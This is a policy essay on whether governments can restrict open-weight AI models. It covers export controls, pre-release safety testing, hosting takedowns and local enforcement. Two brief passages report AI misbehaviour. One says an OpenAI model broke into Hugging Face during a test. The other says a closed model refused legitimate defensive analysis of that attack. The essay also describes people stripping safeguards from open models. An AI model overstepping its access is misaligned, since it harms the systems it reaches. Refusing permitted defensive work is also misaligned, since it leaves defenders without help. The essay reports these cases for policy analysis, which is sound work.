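Amodei asked the United States to take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hinder Anthropic's competitors. Just Security sees the crackdown on distillation as an indirect way to get rid of Chinese models, since officials could use unproven claims of distillation to ban them. It recommends that companies take complaints about distillation to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports that infringe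 American intellectual property.

### Slowing the next release

A later U.S. Commerce Department rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, uses license requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers outside China. Companies had been renting these chips instead of importing them. The rule does not prohibit Moonshot from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them.

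The new rule may still delay future models. According to people quoted anonymously in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

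These delays would have a limited effect on local users. If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, as it does now, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Developers can also look for ways to use less computing. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size.

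US chip restrictions can slow AI training in China, but they may also give Chinese companies another reason to publish the models they train. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese startups have too few chips to serve all their users while training the next model. If a startup releases the weights, companies with more hardware can run the model, and the startup still gets attention from investors and potential employees.

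The restrictions also affect harmless models as much as dangerous ones, because they limit a company's computing power before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

### Testing before release

Testing would let a state object only to models that turn out to be dangerous. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modeled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI, the government's AI testing center, run a network of approved auditors. Just Security says the proposals would all test for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. It calls for requiring companies to pass such tests before offering a model on the American market.

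A fair test of an open-weight model has to be stricter than a test of a hosted one. A hosted model that can explain how to make a weapon might pass because it refuses to do so and because the company monitors its users. Somebody with the weights can remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring, so the examiner would need to measure what the model can do without these safeguards before it is released. Amodei thinks developers may find ways to make open weights safer, and wants tests to show whether they have succeeded.

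American officials can test a model that is already online without the foreign developer's help. The US standards institute NIST made a preliminary assessment of K3, which Just Security takes as evidence that reviewing Chinese models is feasible. But if K3 had failed, the United States could only have kept it off the American market, and Moonshot could still have released the weights from Beijing. Just Security adds that regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a problem. That would stop companies from offering the model to customers, but it would not stop people who had saved a copy from using it.

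Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. China already reviews models before developers can offer them to its public, but the review deals mainly with political content. In September 2026 the US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

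Regulators would also have to decide how dangerous a model must be before they block its release, and blocking a release can harm defenders. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and rejected it. Hugging Face then analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. A company could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but the victim of an attack may not have time to apply for one.

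Amodei expects biology to favor attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses take years, so a regulator could reasonably use a stricter standard for biological weapons than for hacking.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act already requires some testing, but developers don't need permission to publish. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU for officials to deal with.

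K3 is probably close to this threshold or above it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. K3 uses about 103 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, an earlier and smaller model, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

The Commission can fine developers who break the rules, and it can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that sells in Europe has good reason to comply, but once the weights are public, the company can do little more than delete its own download page. The duty to protect a model from theft also has little purpose after the developer gives the files away. These rules would be most useful if fear of a fine led a developer to test the model properly and hold back a dangerous one.

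### China's draft export controls

China is the country best placed to stop weights from being published, since most of the leading open-weight developers are there. Webster has no doubt that the government could do it, through law or other means. He concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

The government has reasons to allow these releases, which bring Chinese technology into companies around the world and undercut expensive American competitors. At a conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

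Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. The commerce ministry was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting transfers abroad, according to a July 21 *Financial Times* report cited in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

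On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). The proposal covers large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, but exempts technology that developers have already made public. The ministries took comments until November 15, but from the first day of that period until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list.

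The draft would treat a model on a foreign customer's own computers differently from the same model on a Chinese company's servers. The commerce ministry explained that the distinction depends on whether restricted technology leaves China (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Installing a restricted model abroad therefore counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, website or other online service does not. The ministry also excluded lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. In June, the United States had taken nearly the opposite approach to online access by treating a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export.

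The main text of the announcement sets no size threshold and leaves the technical definitions to an annex. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which said the draft also covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and models that rank among the ten most capable in the world.

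| Model | Parameters | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Exempt, because the weights are already public |
| GLM-5.5, unreleased in late November | About 3 trillion | Restricted, but an open release would qualify for an automatic license |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | Below the size threshold; restricted only if it meets another test |

If Z.AI is right about GLM-5.4, size alone would be a poor measure of danger. The computing test would miss K3 as well, unless Moonshot trained it on more than about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2. Ranking models by capability avoids both problems, but a model's rank depends on which tests officials choose, and a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous.

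The draft currently does little to stop publication. Open releases of AI technology qualify for automatic licenses, which the ministry says companies will receive almost as soon as they apply. The same CCTV-linked account reported on October 22, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

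Registrants must state on the form who will receive the technology and in which country. These questions make sense for a sale to one foreign bank, but a developer that posts weights on Hugging Face can't answer them. Officials can still learn from a registration that a release is coming, while one company holds the files and there is time to intervene.

The draft would prohibit some exports outright, including AI technology for generating and altering malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibitions also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The malicious code prohibition could extend to general-purpose models, because a good one can often write malicious code after someone removes its safeguards. The ministry says the controls are narrow and that most AI will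 remain free to export, but officials would have some room to interpret the list more strictly.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. That seems right. The ministry could make automatic licenses discretionary without creating a new system, and a company that ignored a refusal would risk its business in China. A refusal would apply only to new models, since the draft exempts those already public.

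### Holdouts, thefts and leaks

Preventing publication works only if every capable developer withholds its weights. The larger British blocks reduced piracy even though some sites stayed open, but a single well-known publisher of weights could supply everyone who wanted a model of that quality.

If only some developers agree not to publish a dangerous kind of model, the length of the delay depends mainly on how far behind the best developer outside the agreement is. Suppose all the leading developers join except one whose models are nine months behind. The public then gets such a model about nine months later than it otherwise would have. If that developer is only one month behind, the delay is a month, however many other companies have joined.

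China's cooperation would therefore matter a great deal but would not be enough, because companies and institutes elsewhere also publish weights, including Nvidia, Google and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States and Mistral in France. The US government would have to restrain the American publishers while answering the constitutional objection that weights are protected speech. Distillation makes the problem harder, because a developer that still publishes weights can narrow the gap with closed models by training on their answers.

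However, there are few possible holdouts, because training a model like K3 takes so much computing power. Control at the source therefore has a better chance than American encryption export rules had in the 1990s, when one programmer could write PGP.

A theft does less damage to such an agreement than a public leak. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model gains a dangerous tool, but it has good reason not to share it. After a leak, anyone can download the file. This happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, which any of the approved applicants could have posted. When a company keeps its weights on its own servers, fewer people are able to leak them, and an unexplained transfer of 1.5 terabytes is easier to notice than an emailed document.

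Even good security may eventually fail. Suppose ten companies each keep a dangerous model private, and each has a 2% chance of a public leak in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% in the first year and 64% over five years. These numbers are only illustrative, but small yearly risks accumulate in this way, so a state would find it much easier to delay a model's spread than to prevent it permanently.

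A delay of a few months could help against cyberattacks. A later release of GLM-5.3, for example, would have given Firefox users more time to receive security fixes before anyone could use the model to turn those fixes into attacks. The same delay would help much less against a biological weapon if, as Amodei fears, preparing a defense takes several years.

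## Can a state stop published weights from spreading?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a state can still act against the companies that store the files, distribute them or run the model for customers. Most people get models from a few large websites, and a court can order those websites to remove a file.

### Where people get weights

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest of these sites. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyzes 2.2 billion downloads from the site made between June 2020 and August 2025.

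Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than any other country's, according to the site's chief executive, Clément Delangue (Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*). An American order to remove Chinese models would therefore affect about two-fifths of the site's downloads, but it would not affect ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. China has banned Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports, so many people there use ModelScope instead, and Delangue's figure doesn't count their ModelScope downloads.

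| Route | Whom a state could order to stop | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | The company that runs the site | Saved copies and copies on other sites |
| Code hosts, such as GitHub | The company that runs the site | Programs that people have already installed |
| Torrents | Sites that list them, and each person who shares the file | Transfers between people who still have the file |
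| Cloud companies that run models for customers | The cloud company | Copies on users' own machines |

GitHub limits the size of files, so it mostly holds the programs that run models rather than the weights. Torrents have no such limit, and some developers use them. The French company Mistral announced its first open-weight model in 2023 by posting a torrent link. At least one website now offers Hugging Face's models as torrents, with Hugging Face as one of the sources. If Hugging Face deleted a model, its torrent would depend on people who still had a copy.

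Sharing a model as large as Kimi K3 from home connections would be slow. A volunteer uploading at 20 megabits a second would need about a week to send one complete copy. Thirty such volunteers could supply about four copies a day, not counting the pieces downloaders pass to each other. This couldn't replace Hugging Face for the general public, but it would be enough for a few criminal groups.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

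Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention program, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of December 4, Nvidia still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and won't require customers to use Nvidia's chips.

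The department is concerned about competition, but the purchase could also affect how Hugging Face responds to government pressure. Nvidia needs export licenses to sell some of its chips abroad, so American officials can put pressure on it. But Nvidia also sells more chips when people run open models, and it signed the July letter against restricting them. Nvidia could give in more easily than an independent Hugging Face would, or spend more on resisting.

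One commenter on Hugging Face predicted limits on downloads and said he was already building a torrent-based alternative, which was still in early testing. If many people followed him, the purchase would weaken Hugging Face as a chokepoint before any government had tried to use it.

### Meta's attempt to recall LLaMA

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. On March 3 somebody posted a torrent of the files, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. By the next day people had also put copies on Hugging Face.

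Meta sent takedown requests for those copies on March 6, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a short program that downloaded the leaked files from another server. GitHub removed the program the next day, although it contained none of the weights.

Both companies acted quickly, but nobody ran the torrent as a service, so Meta had no company to notify. Meanwhile, a programmer had released llama.cpp, which let people run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Meta's notices made the model less convenient to get for people who didn't use torrents, but they didn't stop a community from forming around it.

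Meta's takedown notices were never tested for long, because in July 2023 it released Llama 2, a better model that almost anyone could download, and people had little reason to look for the leaked one. The notices also relied on copyright, which may not protect weights. A state that banned a model wouldn't need copyright, but it would still have to find everyone sharing the torrent.

### What Hugging Face removes

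Hugging Face already prohibits models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the AI newsletter Transformer.

That is only about one in 460 of the site's models, and the count is rough. Several entries may be versions of the same model in different sizes, and some uploaders may have removed safeguards without adding a tag. The count also doesn't show how many people use these models or what they use them for.

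In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. The uploader's other altered version of the model stayed online, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the two versions differently. If the advertising was the reason, an uploader could keep the same file online by describing it more cautiously.

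The developer of a tool for removing models' safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Models without safeguards do have lawful uses, such as security research that a closed model refuses to help with, as one refused Hugging Face in July.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he says offering altered models to everyone on a popular site is different. The British piracy blocks support this distinction. Removing altered models from Hugging Face could discourage a teenager who wants to try hacking, even if it had little effect on a professional.

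Earlier removals were also uneven. In July 2025 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face had removed only some of the models the newsletter had pointed out to it. 404 Media found that the company had taken down models imitating Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. In these cases the company seems to have acted on individual complaints without looking for similar models.

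Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the small applications that run on its servers. When it closes a Space, that Space stops working for everyone. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the site's most prominent image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of the nine models produced an undressed version on request. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

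AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, also created its own Spaces and found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize a person, and nearly 7% targeted a minor. People who look for a free image editor on Hugging Face may not be typical of AI users, but some of them want images that the site's rules forbid.

Two days after the study came out, a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before making them public. The study also raised a problem for European lawmakers, who were close to banning "nudify" apps. Stan (2026) explains in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a tool that undresses people doesn't have to be an app, so a ban on apps could miss it.

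In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. Hugging Face could use a similar tool to find and close hundreds of Spaces. People without a suitable graphics card would then need to find another service, but anyone who had downloaded the underlying model could keep using it at home.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Payment companies put pressure on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that the site had about 231,000 models in January 2025. Nearly all were adapters, small files that change what a larger model draws. About 15% of the adapters, roughly 33,000, were for generating images of particular people.

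A fairly small group made these models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 2,804 users had uploaded models labeled as celebrities, an average of 12 each, although not everyone depicted was famous. Users added almost 2,400 more models in December 2024.

To satisfy its payment companies, Civitai first banned some kinds of pornography, stopped users from making money from pictures of real people, and made those pictures harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Its card processor still stopped serving the site on May 22, 2025. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* says the company had enough money for several months and would accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers in the meantime.

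On the day the processor left, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even those suitable for children. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says that specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks. It also mentions new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week to combat nonconsensual intimate images. The payment companies probably determined the timing, but the new laws also put pressure on the site.

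Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but users had been saving copies since earlier that month. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given the models meaningless names such as "Test model" and built a separate website that identified each one. Many other users had moved to a competitor, Tensor.Art, which then restricted similar content because of its own payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

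About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked. People may have kept the others privately or posted them elsewhere, and the archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. A better measure would be how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban, but no such count exists.

The disguised names shouldn't have prevented Hugging Face from finding the copies. 404 Media found them using a list from Wagner and Cetinic that included each deleted file's digital fingerprint. Hugging Face could have compared those fingerprints with those of the files it hosted. This would have caught only unaltered copies, but it would have made the archivists do more work.

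Civitai regained card payments in October 2025 by turning a version of its site without adult content into a separate platform (Civitai, 2025). The payment company Stripe agreed to serve it, which Civitai later credited to its own moderation system. The payment companies had thus got rid of the models of real people and kept card payments away from pornography, but the main site still let people generate adult images.

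This pressure worked because Civitai needs card processors to sell memberships and credits for making images. It would not work on a volunteer who shares a torrent and takes no payments. Hugging Face has paying customers, so payment companies could probably influence it too, but they would first need a reason to object to text models. They are used to treating pornography as a risk, but a model that can write malicious code looks to them much like any other business software.

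### MacCarthy, Peng and Mollick on a ban

MacCarthy thinks a ban could reach hosting sites and cloud companies and leave dangerous models as marginal as dark-web goods, but also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposite view. Peng says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", and that a US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files.

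Peng's estimate of "minutes" is accurate for some models and some users. At 100 megabits a second, the compressed weights of Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on one graphics card, take 18 minutes to download. K3 takes a day and a half at that speed, but a data center with a connection a hundred times faster could download it in about 21 minutes. A government that waited until after publication to decide on a ban would act too late to prevent thousands of copies.

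A ban might still reduce use after a model's release, because most future users won't have saved a copy in the first hour. They will look for one when they need it, perhaps months later, and by then it may no longer be on Hugging Face. A US ban would also affect people in other countries, contrary to what Peng suggests. When Hugging Face deletes a model, people in every country lose that download page, just as foreign users of Tornado Cash lost websites and wallet services because of American sanctions.

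Removing a model from Hugging Face alone would resemble the British block of The Pirate Bay, which left other torrent sites open. The obvious alternative would be ModelScope, and Alibaba, which runs it, would have little reason to enforce an American ban. Action against several hosts would be more like the larger British blocks or the Tornado Cash sanctions, which reduced use more than the Pirate Bay block did. But someone who wants a particular model only has to find it once.

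MacCarthy's comparison with the dark web is less reassuring than he intends. Archetyp, a single dark-web market, had more than 600,000 users, even though they had to pay, wait for a parcel and give a stranger an address. A banned model would be free to download. Most people would probably ignore it, but it could still have many users.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, distinguishes ending corporate use of open models from ending downloads. This distinction helps explain why MacCarthy and Peng disagree. A ban could end most corporate use quickly, because companies buy services from large suppliers and have lawyers who read the rules. It seems much less likely to end downloads, especially by hackers, who were the least willing to give up Tornado Cash.

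K3 is also so large that most criminals who wanted to run it at a normal speed would have to rent computing power. A ban that covered the large American cloud companies would force them to find a foreign supplier, use a stolen account or hide what they were running. Peng's argument is stronger for a smaller model that runs on a single gaming graphics card.

MacCarthy wants the US to require every model sold there to pass US safety tests, which he argues would give China more reason to cooperate on dangerous models. He thinks the current US review program gives up this leverage because it is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models. If China cooperated, the two governments could remove a model from both Hugging Face and ModelScope. People could still share it by torrent, but it would be about as hard to get as the leaked LLaMA was after Meta sent takedown notices.

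### Making American hosts liable

A reported American plan would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Under a liability rule, each company must decide how much legal risk to accept, whereas under a ban officials decide which models must go. A company may therefore remove more than the law requires. ACINQ, for example, withdrew its payment app Phoenix from American app stores although the app had no mixer.

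Hugging Face could react in the same way and delete harmless Chinese models along with dangerous ones. It would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. An American university might fine-tune a Qwen model on medical questions and publish a version that is still mostly Alibaba's work. If the rule covered such versions, Hugging Face would have to trace the origins of many models, and some uploaders would conceal those origins, as Civitai's archivists did.

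Existing American law gives the government little basis for such a rule. Stout points out that putting a company on the Entity List doesn't stop an American from downloading its model. Export regulations also generally exempt software that anyone can get for free. The government could try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which it used against Tornado Cash, but that law exempts informational materials. Courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

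Copyright law would be no easier to use after the Supreme Court's decision in the Cox case. Congress could write a new law for AI models, but the publishers would argue that weights are protected speech.

Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court. The government could model them on its earlier restrictions on the Russian software company Kaspersky. Such a rule would fit a cloud company that charges customers to run K3 much better than a website that gives the files away. Companies would probably stop using the model while anyone could still download it, an outcome that Mollick's distinction allows for.

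Lawmakers could also write a narrower rule that makes a host liable only if it keeps a model online after an official has found that model dangerous and told the host to remove it. Hugging Face and GitHub complied with Meta's notices within days, so they could probably comply with notices from officials too. They wouldn't have to judge 3 million models in advance or remove a model just because it came from China. The rule would still miss altered copies under new names unless hosts also had to search for them, and testing what each model can do would cost far more than comparing fingerprints.

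## Can a state reach the people who run a model at home?

Even if every host removes a model, people who saved a copy can keep using it, and the state has to find them before it can stop them. Downloading leaves records. A site like Hugging Face can log a user's IP address, an internet provider can see that a customer connected to the site, and anyone who joins a torrent can record the other participants' addresses. Running the model afterward requires no network connection and leaves no record outside the computer.

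The state may learn of the use later if the output leaves the machine as a phishing email, a network attack or a shared picture. Even then, the email usually doesn't show which model wrote it or whether the model ran locally.

Download records are a poor guide to who still has a model, and they would name a great many harmless people.

### How police find illegal files on file-sharing networks

Police have more practice enforcing the ban on child sexual abuse images than any other ban on private files. They find many offenders through peer-to-peer networks, using software that automates much of the search.

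Investigators start with a list of digital fingerprints of images from earlier cases. Their software joins the network like an ordinary user and looks for files with those fingerprints. When another computer offers one, the software records that computer's network address and the time, and usually downloads the file from that computer alone, so that investigators can prove where it came from. The police then make the internet provider identify the customer who had that address, and ask a judge for a warrant to search the home. The record companies often sued based on the address alone, but a search can show who had the files.

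In a 2014 study, Wolak, Liberatore and Levine used a year of data from one of these programs to count 244,920 American computers that shared known abuse images on the Gnutella network. Wolak and other colleagues estimated that American police made about 4,900 arrests for possessing such images in 2009, including cases detected by other methods. The two figures cover different years, and one person may use several computers, but police evidently had far more suspects than they could arrest. They could still choose their targets well, because fewer than 1% of the computers shared 100 or more of the files, and taking those offline could have removed up to 30% of the known images from the network.

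With this method, an investigator's program can detect a file only while another computer is offering or requesting it. It can't find a file on a disk once the owner has closed the file-sharing program, and it won't detect an altered copy.

A state could use the same method against people who download a banned model by torrent. It would work quite well for Kimi K3, because such a large download keeps a home user connected for a long time. Investigators would have much less time with a small model. After either download, the user can leave the torrent and run the model for years. Any pictures the model makes will be new, so their fingerprints won't be on a police list until somebody else has found them.

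Police can also reach people through the companies that store their files. American companies must report abuse images they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) describes the case of Adam Blocker, whose files Dropbox had reported. He argued that Dropbox's cooperation with the center made its search a government search, subject to the Fourth Amendment, but the appeals court was skeptical.

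Britain now requires certain online services to report abuse material to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. These reports will not reveal a file that stays on its owner's computer.

### Removing DeepSeek from the Pentagon

A state can most easily enforce a ban on an AI model on computers it owns. The US defense act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, and from any business in which High Flyer owns at least 20%. The Pentagon can make exceptions for purposes such as scientific research, security testing and counterterrorism. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* contains a separate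 ban for the intelligence agencies.

The act is much less strict with other Chinese developers. The secretary of defense only has to consider excluding their models, and only if he finds that they threaten national security. The act therefore doesn't, by itself, remove Kimi K3 from any Pentagon computer.

Contractors may not use DeepSeek's models for Pentagon work, but the rule allows them to use the models for other customers. *AI supply chain and security*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the rule as one of a series of similar bans on foreign technology, the best known of which covered Huawei's equipment. A contractor's employee who runs DeepSeek at home for fun does not break the rule.

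### The Hawley bill

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban that would apply to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. TechInformed (2025) reported that this would stop individual Americans from downloading models such as R1, and that those who did could face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The prison term comes from export control law. The bill would apply that law's criminal penalties to people who willfully break the import ban.

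It is less clear whether the bill would cover most downloads. It doesn't define importing, and somebody in Ohio who downloads R1 from an American server may not be bringing anything into the country. It doesn't ban possession either, so people could apparently download Chinese models during the 180 days and keep using them. Prosecutors would also need to show that a later download was willful.

In other respects the bill is very broad. It counts anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI as AI technology, including graphics processors and hard drives made for that purpose. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that it could weaken American technology instead of protecting it. According to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, the bill was still in committee in July 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

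The release of Kimi K3 revived interest in a general ban on Chinese models. In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras asks how such a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved. He wants the government to punish harmful conduct such as fraud and trade-secret theft, and points out that it can refuse to buy Chinese models without forbidding everyone else to run them. As general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, he has a commercial interest in the outcome. But his question about local servers is a good one, because an import ban would do little about model files already on them.

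### Britain's ban on possessing a tool

Britain has passed a law that applies to files already on a home computer, but only for one kind of tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image generator. The definition covers programs, "information in electronic form" and services, which is broad enough to include model weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

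The tool must be "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. A general image model like Stable Diffusion, which runs on many home computers, probably doesn't qualify just because a user could misuse it. An adapter trained on abuse images clearly would. A model whose owner has removed its safeguards is a harder case, because people also remove safeguards for other reasons, including to make legal pornography.

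Suspects have two main defences to a possession charge, and must prove whichever one they use. One is that they didn't know what the tool was and had no reason to suspect it. The other is that somebody sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Hosting companies are not liable if they didn't know that a user had uploaded such a tool and remove it promptly once they find out.

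The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text still listed section 72 as not in force on July 28, so prosecutors could not have used it before then.

Parliament took a different approach to "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate pictures of real people. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), a Home Office guide for police, describes offences that apply to people who make or supply the tools. Police can look for suppliers online because suppliers have to advertise, while someone who only possesses a tool doesn't need to tell anyone.

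Police will probably find most illegal image generators while searching a computer for something else. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power that could help at the border. A customs officer who reasonably suspects that someone has abuse images can make them unlock their devices, and refusing is a crime. Away from the border, British police generally need a judge's permission to demand a password.

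### How police caught people who made illegal images

The American case against Steven Anderegg shows how police can catch a local user and how hard it can be to punish one for what he keeps at home. The government alleges that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop with add-ons that let it draw genitals, and used it to make realistic sexual images of young children, according to the appeals court's opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors say police found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them abuse images, according to The Independent.

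In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor and had explained how he made them. Police connected the account to Anderegg and searched his home. Nobody had detected Stable Diffusion running on his laptop, so he would have been much harder to find if he had kept the images to himself.

Prosecutors said somebody at Anderegg's home had tried to download abuse material over a peer-to-peer network in 2020, according to a copy of a 2024 news report on the site techyes. If that is right, investigators could notice an attempt to get files from other people, but not the later production of thousands of images on a laptop.

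Two other cases also began with contact between the suspect and someone else. Hugh Nelson, a British man, used 3D-modeling software with an AI function to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Police identified him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer in a chatroom. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for this and other offences, including encouraging the rape of children. In Denmark, police arrested a man who made abuse images with AI and sold access to them on his website. Europol used the case to identify 273 suspected users in other countries and announced 25 arrests in February 2025.

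These cases can't show how many people make such images and never share them. Someone who contacts no one is unlikely to appear in court records, so the records make local users look easier to catch than they are.

### Can Americans keep such images at home?

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The other three charges remain.

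The judges relied mainly on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish people merely for keeping obscene material at home. It later allowed states to ban home possession of abuse images of real children, because the photographs record a crime and the market for them encourages more abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to apply that reasoning to images made without any real child. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real child, so *Stanley* protected him.

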